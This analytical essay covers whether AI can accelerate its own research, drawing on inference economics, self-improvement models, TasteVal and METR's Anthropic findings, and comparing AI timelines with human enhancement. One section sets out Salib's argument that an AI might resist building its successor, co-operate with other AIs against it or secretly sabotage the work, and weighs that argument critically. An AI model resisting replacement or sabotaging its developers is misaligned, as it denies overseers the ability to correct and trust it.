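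Amdahl's law, which limits a speedup by the share of the work that doesn't get faster, can explain the difference. Suppose a task took 100 minutes at the standard speed, and the model spent 88.5 of them writing and the other 11.5 on things such as running programs and waiting for search results. Writing 14 times as fast cuts the 88.5 minutes to 6.3, so the whole task takes 17.8 minutes, which is 5.6 times as fast.

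The model spends nearly two-thirds of the remaining time on work other than writing. Doubling the writing speed again would raise the overall gain only from 5.6 to 6.8, and a model that wrote infinitely fast would still be less than nine times as fast as the original. This estimate treats the "up to" figure as the model's average writing speed. If the model averaged only ten times the standard writing speed during the test, the other work took about 9 percent of the original time and the limit on the overall gain is about elevenfold. Engineers can also speed up the search engines and programs that a model uses, which would raise the limit further.

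Er describes a second test on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Ultrafast finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, seven times as long, although Ultrafast writes tokens 11 times as fast. The two models may have used different numbers of tokens, so this comparison is weaker than the one on GDPval.

Faster versions of newer models soon followed. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) describes a service that runs on Nvidia chips and writes up to eight times as fast as the standard service. Harris gives only the ratio, so it isn't clear how the service's speed compares with 750 tokens a second. In a modest case of machines speeding up machines, with human engineers still involved, OpenAI used its own internal models to improve the software that runs Astra on these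 chips.

By November, some individual subscribers could use Ultrafast with the still newer GPT-6.2 models. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers praised Astra for finding problems that other models missed. They also complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops or gave up too early, and in one case days of attempted improvements made a program run worse. OpenAI said it had made substantial changes just before the launch, which some testers may have missed. More speed would only make a model repeat an unproductive loop faster.

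Models could probably run much faster. Gwern Branwen's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025) starts from a demonstration in which a smaller model wrote 1,500 tokens a second and finished a short program in a second and a half. Branwen lists ways to cut the time further, including shorter reasoning, programming languages designed for models, and chips with one model's weights built into the circuits. Branwen guesses that together they might cut it to about 10 milliseconds. Each method is plausible, but nobody has combined them. Some would make the model worse, and a chip with fixed weights could not run the next model.

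### Why speed costs extra

As noted earlier, a chip that serves many instances together wastes less time fetching weights from memory, but it runs each instance more slowly.

The trade-off can be steep. Suppose each step takes 10 milliseconds to fetch the weights, however many instances share them, plus 0.1 milliseconds of work for each instance. With one instance, a step takes 10.1 milliseconds, so the chip produces 99 tokens a second. With 200 instances, a step takes 30 milliseconds, so each instance gets only 33 tokens a second, but the chip produces 6,667 in total. Serving one instance alone makes it three times as fast, but each token costs 67 times as much.

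An operator can also divide the weights among more chips, so that each has less to fetch. But the chips must then exchange results at every layer, and beyond a certain number of chips, the exchange adds more time than the reduced fetching saves. This is why Epoch AI's Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, compares chips by their memory and the connections between them as well as by how much arithmetic they can do.

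Cerebras avoids most of the fetching by making a chip the size of a dinner plate, with 44 gigabytes of very fast memory. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model, at roughly 800 gigabytes, would need at least 19 of these chips, not counting space for the instances' memory states.

Prices follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the standard speed, and the company's *Fast mode* puts the price at twice the standard rate per token. Its *Flagship models* lists a million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra at $50, or $300 with Ultrafast, which is six times the price for up to eight times the speed. For GPT-6.2, Ultrafast costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that. Customers who can wait eight hours get 40 percent off. These figures show what customers pay for speed, not what it costs OpenAI to provide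 it, and the threefold rate looks like an introductory offer.

### One fast instance or many slow ones

If running one instance ten times as fast cost no more than running ten copies, the faster instance would nearly always be better. It could do ten separate jobs in turn, finishing the first in a tenth of the time and the last when ten ordinary copies would finish theirs. It could also complete a single long chain of reasoning ten times as fast, while ten copies couldn't speed that up at all.

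The parallel penalty makes the difference larger. If λ is 0.5, ten copies make only 3.2 times as much progress as one, while the fast instance makes ten times as much. The main exception is work that benefits from several independent attempts, but even there the fast instance can make ten fresh attempts with different instructions. It might have difficulty if it had to keep all ten jobs in memory at once.

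In practice, faster instances cost more per token. An instance that writes eight times as many tokens per hour, at six times the price per token, costs 48 times as much per hour. The same money would pay for 48 ordinary copies, which together make 48^λ times as much progress as one.

| λ | Progress of 48 ordinary copies | Progress of one instance at 8 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 8 |
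| 0.5 | 6.9 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 10.2 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 8 |

At these prices, speed is the better buy only if λ is below about 0.54. This assumes that an instance spends all its time writing. If 11.5 percent of the original time is spent on other things, as in the GDPval example, the fast instance is only about 4.4 times as fast overall, though it also uses fewer tokens an hour. The break-even λ is then about 0.45.

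Estimates of λ for research range from about 0.2 to 0.85, so neither choice is clearly right, and a sensible developer would use both. It could pay for speed on steps that hold up other work and use cheap, slow copies for work that divides easily. Er similarly advises customers to use Ultrafast for their most important problems and the standard service for routine tasks that can run in parallel.

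### Solomonoff's speed explosion

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, argued that machine researchers could speed up their own progress without limit. A simple version, which Yudkowsky popularised in the 1990s, goes like this:

1. Researchers double the speed of computers every two years.
2. At some point the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers.
3. After the next doubling they think twice as fast, so the two years' work for the doubling after that takes them one year.
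4. The one after that takes six months, then three, and so on.

This is the earlier arithmetic of doublings with *r* = 0.5, but the first doubling takes two years, so ten take just under four years.

The argument is useful for testing the parity claim because it doesn't depend on the machines getting cleverer. Its weak point is step 3, which assumes that everything done in the two years speeds up. Designing a chip is largely thinking, but making one takes months in a factory, and the chemical processes there don't speed up when the designers think faster.

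Suppose steps that never get faster take up 11.5 percent of each two-year period, or about 2.8 months. Ten doublings then take 5.8 years instead of four. More importantly, the time between doublings levels off at about 2.8 months. That is no longer an explosion in the sense used here, although it would still be far faster than anything in the history of computing. If half of the two years can't be shortened, no doubling takes less than a year.

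Another problem is that most gains in chips since the early 2000s have come from doing more operations at once rather than doing sequential work faster. Processor clock speeds rose quickly before then but have risen only slowly since. A speed explosion needs improvements like those Cerebras made, and it's hard to tell how many more of those there are.

### The dog that thinks faster

Even unlimited speed might not be enough to solve a given problem. Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, asked in 1993 whether a thousand years of a dog's thoughts would add up to any human insight. Walsh uses the same example to argue against the intelligence explosion, saying that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who answered Walsh's objections one by one in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017),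 considered speed more important than Walsh did.

Walsh is right about the dog, but a dog can't play chess at all. In Erdil's example, chess programs on home computers in 1997 could match the best humans if they had enough time, so on a fast enough computer they would have matched them at normal playing speed. A mind that can already do a kind of work can use extra speed to do it better, by checking more possibilities before the deadline or by making several attempts and keeping the best.

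Language models seem more like the chess program than the dog, at least on problems with checkable answers, because their results improve when they write out more reasoning. Each further addition usually helps less, and a model that lacks a necessary idea may keep producing bad answers however long it runs.

Speed can make up for a lack of intelligence in other ways. Branwen mentions a robot hand that always wins at rock-paper-scissors. It uses a high-speed camera to detect what the person's hand is starting to do, then makes the winning shape in time. It needs no understanding of its opponent. This works because the game rewards reacting first, which scientific research seldom does.

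### Where the world sets the pace

Much of science depends on experiments, and an experiment doesn't finish sooner because the scientist who planned it thinks faster. Suppose a laboratory comes up with ten hypotheses a month and can test ten. If AI lets it come up with 140 a month but it can still test only ten, its backlog of untested hypotheses grows by 130 a month.

A longer list of untested ideas can help if it lets the laboratory choose better ones to test. But the laboratory still gets only ten results a month, so each result would have to be worth 14 times as much for progress to keep up with the thinking.

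OpenAI gives a more hopeful example from its own research. Its staff often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning. OpenAI says Ultrafast is letting them repeat this cycle several times in a working day, but it gives no measurements. The gain should be large if an AI agent spent most of the night writing code and analysing data. It should be small if most of the night was spent training models, because a training run doesn't finish sooner when the agent that started it writes faster.

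A fast thinker can make better use of the time between experiments. It could run more simulations, reread the literature and design a test that settles two questions instead of one, so that the project needs fewer tests. The extra thinking helps most where simulations are reliable, as in much of chip design, and least where nobody knows enough to build a simulation.

The effect of thinking speed therefore varies greatly between fields. A mathematician's proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can often check it in minutes, so thinking 14 times as fast could make progress nearly 14 times as fast. At the other extreme, suppose a team spends a year designing a change to an embryo's genes and then waits ten years to test the child. A machine that did the design work 14 times as fast would cut the total from 11 years to just under 10.1.

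## Whether more and faster researchers produce better models

Copying and speed increase the amount of research, but machines improve themselves only if that research produces better models. A laboratory could run 100,000 instances at 14 times the normal speed and still gain little if none of them found a better way to train a model. The better models also have to add enough further research to make up for ideas getting harder to find. The parity claim is most plausible on this point, because in many human fields each researcher now achieves less than researchers used to.

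### When progress speeds itself up

The equation that economists use for human research, which already served for the parallel penalty, covers software too:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ

*A* is now the level of the software, meaning how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computing. The other symbols mean what they did before.

With human researchers, *I* depends on how many people companies hire. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many instances, so *I* rises in step with *A*. Putting *A* in place of *I* gives

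growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(λ − β).

If λ/β is above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate. If λ/β is below 1, the growth rate falls even though the number of researchers keeps growing. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows an example of each case, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

| λ | β | λ/β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten |
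|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 15% longer | 3.5 years | 20 years |

Even in the accelerating case, improving the software a thousandfold takes almost six years, so a ratio above 1 doesn't have to mean a sudden explosion.

*A* also measures efficiency rather than ability. Genewein and colleagues point out that if each further step in ability takes several times as much effective compute as the last, even exponential growth in effective compute brings only steady progress.

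### Estimates of the ratio

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, concluded from past software progress that the feedback could more than offset diminishing returns even with no new chips. A companion study's central estimate of the ratio was about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Erdil and colleagues had found a ratio of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish.

A range from 0.4 to 3.6 includes both rows of the table, and the data may not be good enough to narrow it much. Nobody has a reliable count of past research effort. Software also improved while computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress that these estimates attribute to researchers may have come from bigger experiments.

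In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how much one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into a single scale, raises the productivity of AI research. They calculate that each point has to raise it by at least 15 percent for progress to keep accelerating with the number of people and chips held fixed. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, roughly three-fifths of that threshold.

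Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The 9 percent comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and they think the figure has been rising. They also warn that the strength of the loop can change, so progress could accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating when something runs short.

### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised Chalmers's use of "intelligence", gives the fullest argument that β will win. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in shallow water and bite at anything. The remaining fish are harder to catch because they live deeper and are warier.

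Drug research fits this pattern of diminishing returns. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad accepts that machines would avoid one cause of the decline, since they can hold far more existing knowledge than a person. But new ideas would still get harder to find, whoever is looking, and even a small decline in returns each round adds up over time.

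Thorstad also puts the burden of proof on believers, because they expect very fast growth to continue until machines are as far above people as people are above mice, and rapid growth usually ends long before that point. For example, a well-known 1960 model of world population fitted past growth well but predicted an infinite population by 2026.

The weak point is Thorstad's main example, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold, and companies kept up the pace by increasing research effort about 18-fold. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. For growth to stay steady, λ times the doublings of effort must equal β times the doublings of transistors, so λ/β is about 5.

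Ideas did get much harder to find, but if the number of researchers had grown as fast as the number of transistors, progress would have sped up enormously, at least until the factories couldn't keep up. Human research slows down partly because better chips and better wheat don't produce more researchers, whereas better AI software does.

This doesn't refute Thorstad's argument, because software may have a lower ratio than chips, and a ratio that has held for forty years may not hold for the next several orders of magnitude. The argument works best against a claim of unlimited growth and is much weaker against a claim that progress will surge for a few years and then flatten out, which could still leave people far behind.

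### Experiments need chips

Thorstad's other main argument is that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. The most obvious candidate is computing power for experiments. Creating a new instance adds no chips, and running it takes up chips that could have been used to test ideas.

How serious this is depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied ten years of data from four leading AI companies and got opposite answers from two reasonable ways of measuring computing power. When they used the raw amount, researchers seemed able to make up for a shortage quite easily. When they measured it relative to the size of the leading models, on the theory that useful experiments have to grow along with the models, extra researchers could hardly make up for a shortage at all. Data from only four companies wasn't enough to show which was right.

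A common compromise in 2026 has been a formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also uses:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

On a fixed set of chips, a hundred times as much labour then gives about 13 times as much progress.

That is enough to reverse the result in the first row of the table. If research effort is this mixture of labour and computing, and the chips stay fixed, effort rises only as *A*^0.55. The exponent in the growth equation becomes 0.55 × 0.6 − 0.4, or −0.07, so each doubling takes 5 percent more time than the last instead of 13 percent less.

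But the result depends on how much compute an experiment needs. If the compute needed for every experiment fell as fast as software improved, the laboratory could run twice as many experiments on the same chips after each doubling, and progress would accelerate again. This seems realistic for ideas that researchers can test on a small model, but it fails for ideas that help only very large models, because testing those requires training one.

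### TasteVal: getting more from each experiment

A laboratory can also make up for a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models do this.

The test has eight research problems, in areas such as selecting training data and training small language models. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results but was not allowed to write code. The same second model did the programming in every run, so that differences in coding skill would not affect the score. Each run had one H100 chip and was limited to 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours overall. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules without AI advice, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard.

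The score is a "compute multiplier". A model that needs 20 hours of chip time to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2, which helps a laboratory as much as a chip that runs experiments twice as fast.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a run with a human expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled every three months since then.

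The quality of the final result shows no such jump. Relative to the experts' results, it has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models have therefore become much faster at matching a good researcher's results, while their ability to surpass them has grown at the old pace. The ability to surpass them probably matters more for an intelligence explosion, though saving chip time does help with the shortage of computing.

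More thinking seems to save chip time too. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, write much more between experiments, it used its chip time 1.38 times as efficiently for 53 percent more money. The margin of error includes no gain, so this is only a hint. If the gain is real, a laboratory that runs short of chips for experiments could spend money on more thinking.

The problems were deliberately easy to score, unlike much real research. On four of the problems, the researchers hid how they would score the results, and the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, whereas the strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that.

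None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either: 72 percent of their submissions combined known methods, 20 percent adjusted a standard recipe, and 8 percent modified an existing method. Genewein and colleagues add that past gains in efficiency came largely from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. A machine that can only tune and combine known methods could therefore contribute a lot, though nobody knows for how long.

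### Longer tasks, weaker judgement

In March 2025 METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, introduced a broader measure called the "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, that a model completes half the time. It was then about an hour. On the original tasks it doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the time horizon would grow from an hour to a full working month, about 170 hours, in about two and a half years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

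The steady gains came on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Some of the new tasks depended more on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models are also weak at picking good research projects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 77 percent of the time. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the model was just over a third of the way from chance to human level.

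It is hard to reward a model in training for success that is vague or takes years to show. So the rapid progress on tasks with checkable results may not carry over to deciding what to work on. A laboratory full of fast, cheap instances could still need people to make those decisions, and those people would become the bottleneck.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Anthropic has reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the average contributor to its codebase added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. That does not mean contributors did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the work. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI sped up nothing else, research output in a standard economic model would rise by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The gain would be smaller if AI writes longer programs than people do for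 the same job.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

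Outsiders can't check most of this. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic's public position in August was that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document, so METR and Anthropic barely disagree on that indicator.

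The cause of the current acceleration is disputed. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in computing for training doesn't explain it. Tadepalli objects that computing for experiments matters too, and counting the chips added for experiments brings AI's share below half. One could still credit AI for those chips, because if it made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give them more chips and might not have done so otherwise. But a model can't get more chips by copying itself, so this part of the speed-up depends on money and factories.

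Doubling overall progress would require a much larger gain for each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Models improve through both better software and more computing for training. If computing grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the experiments don't increase, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.
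3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the figure today may be about ten.

Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the figure at about twelve. This is close to Cotra's answer, but the match proves little. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff in May and found it weak evidence, partly because few people took part and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. As Cotra says, Cotra's answer also changes a lot with the assumptions.

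In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This shows that a better model can make researchers noticeably faster without any change in the researchers themselves. But the study covers one task and compares two AI models with each other, so it doesn't measure how much faster researchers are with either model than with no AI.

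### Help from AI and a closed loop

All of these figures describe people working with AI, where the people choose most of the problems and their companies keep hiring and buying chips. In a closed loop, AI progress would keep accelerating even if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and stress that automating all the research would not guarantee it, since diminishing returns could still prevent it.

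AI could double researchers' output with or without creating a self-improvement loop. If it doubled every researcher's output once and then stopped getting more useful, progress would jump to a faster pace and then stay there or gradually slow down. A loop requires each new model to increase researchers' output further.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links and asks what METR's findings mean for each.

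- Better models have to supply more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than expected.
- More labour has to produce more total research, despite the shortage of chips for experiments. Progress has already roughly doubled without hitting that limit, which rules out the most pessimistic views, but the limit could still appear later.
- More research has to lead to better models. Here the evidence is only slightly more favourable than before.

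Davidson concludes that it "could go either way". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed, noting that METR found no clear bottleneck ahead and that extending the trend would close the loop in less than a year. But one year of data on one company is weak evidence of a trend, and bottlenecks are often hard to see before somebody reaches them.

Whether the self-improvement loop sustains itself depends heavily on how much of the work people still do. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into Cunningham and colleagues' model. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, the loop would sustain itself over most of the plausible range. If a third of the money still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and never if experiments took more than about 30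 percent of the budget. In a second forecasting model, the same doubling time raised the chance that better research judgement alone would set off an explosion from 51 to 88 percent. Jaffe and Sherburn call both calculations naive because they assume that the skill TasteVal measures grows just as fast in real frontier research. The second also assumes that skills TasteVal doesn't test, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate.

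AI does not yet seem able to automate its own research and development. Owen (2026) reaches this conclusion in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

### Whether an AI would build its own replacement

If machines did take over AI research, they might not go along with it. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, starts from the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI and applies them to the AI itself. (Peter Salib, a law professor, uses "want" loosely, for a system that acts as if it had wants.)

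1. A more capable system with different goals is a dangerous rival for resources.
2. An AI that builds a better successor can't be sure that the successor will share its goals. Even copying the goal may not work. If a machine gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, a successor with the same rule is a competitor.
3. An AI of roughly human ability would be clever enough to see this danger, but probably not clever enough to remove it.
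4. So it would rather put off improvement, and several such AIs could co-operate to resist it.

Salib predicts that progress would pause at about human level, at least if the machines had any influence over it. That would produce something like parity, but for a reason unrelated to how hard self-improvement is.

Salib's argument requires an AI that has lasting goals of its own, cares about carrying them out itself and can refuse to help train a successor. An AI that cared only about the total number of paper clips would have less to fear from a successor, provided it could make sure the successor cared about the same thing. So far companies decide when to train a successor, and their current models help because they are given that job. An unwilling AI could try to sabotage the work secretly, but its developer would probably notice poor results on problems with checkable answers. Salib's pause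 seems more likely if machines gain real control over their own development, and by then they might also be better at solving step 3.

### Five days or ten years

TasteVal also gives a good idea of how long a research cycle takes in AI. A complete project, with several rounds of experiments that each build on the last, takes at most 120 hours, or five days. A team would have to wait about ten years to test a child with edited genes. In that time, an AI laboratory could run about 730 such projects one after another, and many more in parallel.

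Training a leading model takes much longer than five days, so most of those 730 projects would test parts of a new model rather than a whole one. Some questions in AI research are also slow to answer, such as whether a new direction was worth pursuing. But the gap is very wide. Jaffe and Sherburn date the start of the faster trend to 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. If a doctor had implanted a selected embryo that day, the child would have been born around the end of August 2026. By then, at one doubling every three months, the best models' compute multiplier would have doubled nearly three times.

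The short cycle would matter even if λ/β turned out to be below 1. In the table's slowing case, software still doubles ten times in 20 years, which is about how long doctors would need to assess the adult health of the first group of edited children.

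## Whether enhanced humans could arrive in time

A couple who choose an embryo by its genetic scores in December 2026 will have a baby in about September 2027, and the child will turn 25 in 2052. That is roughly when today's embryo selection could first add anyone to the research workforce, and with five embryos the expected gain is at most 5.5 IQ points. People who hope that enhanced humans could deal with the dangers of advanced AI want much more. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen has gains of 30 or 50 points in mind. ("HIA" is human intelligence amplification, and "X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something equally final.)

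Gains of that size would need repeated selection, lab-made eggs or large-scale editing. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, estimated in a November 2025 essay that such methods are 15 to 30 years from wide use. Children born this way would then need at least 20 years before they contributed much to science, and a few more to solve any particular problem. Millidge puts the total at 40 to 50 years or more.

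That estimate is for a very large programme. At a very rough $100,000 per child, Millidge calculates that $1 trillion a year, about what companies spend on AI data centres, would pay for ten million children annually. A programme of that size would require artificial wombs, and Millidge knows of no animal embryo that has developed in one from fertilisation to birth. A programme for a few thousand children could rely on ordinary pregnancies and might start years sooner, but the children would take just as long to grow up.

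Enhancing adults would avoid that wait. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, Benson-Tilsen doubts that it would be faster overall, because nobody knows what change would make an adult brain much smarter. Researchers would have to try one thing after another, and each trial would take months or years. With genes, they can start from data on living people. Benson-Tilsen expects the adult route to take decades too, unless an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project funds many experiments at once.

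### Fast and slow forecasts of AI

The shortest prominent forecasts leave no time for enhanced humans to arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 a company will probably have AI that could replace its entire human research staff. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In both forecasts, they assume that nobody deliberately slows progress by much.

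In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) says fully automated AI research in 2027 is possible but somewhat less likely than not. Tadepalli (2026) is more doubtful in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. Evidence that AI can automate AI research doesn't show that it will soon match experts in everything else, because that may require data it can't collect quickly.

The slowest of the recent forecasts comes from a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what they said in April and May. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that does two things:

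- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert's date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date is 2047.

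These dates leave out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the probabilities by 0.8 gives the experts' overall chance of AGI as roughly 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. The table shows how old the enhanced children would be at each date.

| Forecast | Date | Child selected in 2026 | First children of the stronger methods, by Millidge's estimate |
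|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 35–65% chance | Before 2028 | A few months old | Not born |
| Panel's experts, 25% point | 2039 | 11 | Not born |
| Superforecasters' median | 2047 | 19 | 7 at most |
| Experts' median | 2050 | 22 | 10 at most |
| Experts' 75% point | 2065 | 37 | 10 to 25 |

Even the panel's middle dates are too early for strong enhancement, but its figures still leave about a 40 percent chance that AGI won't exist in 2065, when the oldest of those children could be 25. Anyone who trusts the panel therefore has good reason to take enhancement seriously, but the forecasts from Lifland and colleagues leave almost no reason to do so, at least as a way of preparing for AI.

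The panel probably underestimated how fast AI would progress. Its experts expected AI to complete tasks of about 3.4 hours, at an 80 percent success rate, by the end of 2026. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that experts had underestimated it too, though by less than superforecasters and the public.

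The fast forecasts are not very stable either. Less than three months before the November update, its most bullish forecaster gave AI that could replace a company's researchers only an even chance of arriving before 2029. But even if that AI arrived ten years later than the fast forecasts predict, the stronger methods of human enhancement would not yet have produced any children.

### What a small chance of being in time is worth

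Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years, but argues that it can be worth pursuing even for someone who thinks this likely. Suppose AGI has the same chance *p* of arriving each year until it does. The chance that it hasn't arrived after *t* years is then (1 − *p*)ᵗ. If enhanced people would save the world from AGI as long as they were ready first, having them ready in 40 years instead of 50 lowers the risk by (1 − *p*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰.

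| Chance each year | Median wait | No AGI after 40 years | No AGI after 50 years | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 point |
| 30% | 1.9 years | Less than one in a million | Less than one in a million | Practically none |

The first two rows are Benson-Tilsen's examples. Reducing the risk of human extinction by one point would be very valuable, but the calculation assumes that the enhanced people are certain to succeed. If they had a one-in-five chance, the 5.2-point reduction would shrink to about one point.

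The yearly chance of AGI may also not be constant. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2035, and that if it doesn't, present methods have stalled and the chance drops to 2 percent a year. There is then an 11 percent chance that AGI still hasn't arrived by 2066, and having enhanced people ready ten years sooner would raise the chance that they arrive before AGI by about 2 percentage points. Whether they arrive in time therefore depends mostly on how likely AI is to stall, which is hard to infer from a forecaster's median date.

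Benson-Tilsen suggests that enhancement might also help before any of the enhanced children grow up. If people could see another way to get cures and cheap energy, they would have less reason to take risks with AGI. Benson-Tilsen presumes this effect is not very large, which seems right, since many developers also want money and status.

### The proposal to halt AI first

A government that stopped AI development would change the timetable altogether. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want all governments to do this and then to invest heavily in human enhancement. They make the case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Benson-Tilsen's view is very similar. As premises:

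1. If anyone built superintelligence with today's knowledge, it would probably kill everyone.
2. Alignment, which means giving an AI goals that are safe for people, is possible but too hard for today's researchers. They can't even reliably tell when they have solved it.
3. The first attempt has to work, so they can't learn by trial and error.
4. They can't leave the problem to AI, because a system clever enough to solve it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer.
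5. People one or two steps beyond Einstein might solve it, because they would notice their own mistakes and wishful thinking.
6. Such people would have ordinary human motives, so others could trust them more than an AI.
7. They could not win a race against AI companies, so the companies have to stop first.

Someone who rejects the first premise has little reason to accept the rest, since a halt would then sacrifice a great deal and save nobody. The fourth premise contradicts an idea that Yudkowsky and Soares admit appeals to AI researchers. But AI might not have to solve the whole problem. It could do the parts people can check, such as finding flaws in a proposed method, and leave a smaller problem for human researchers.

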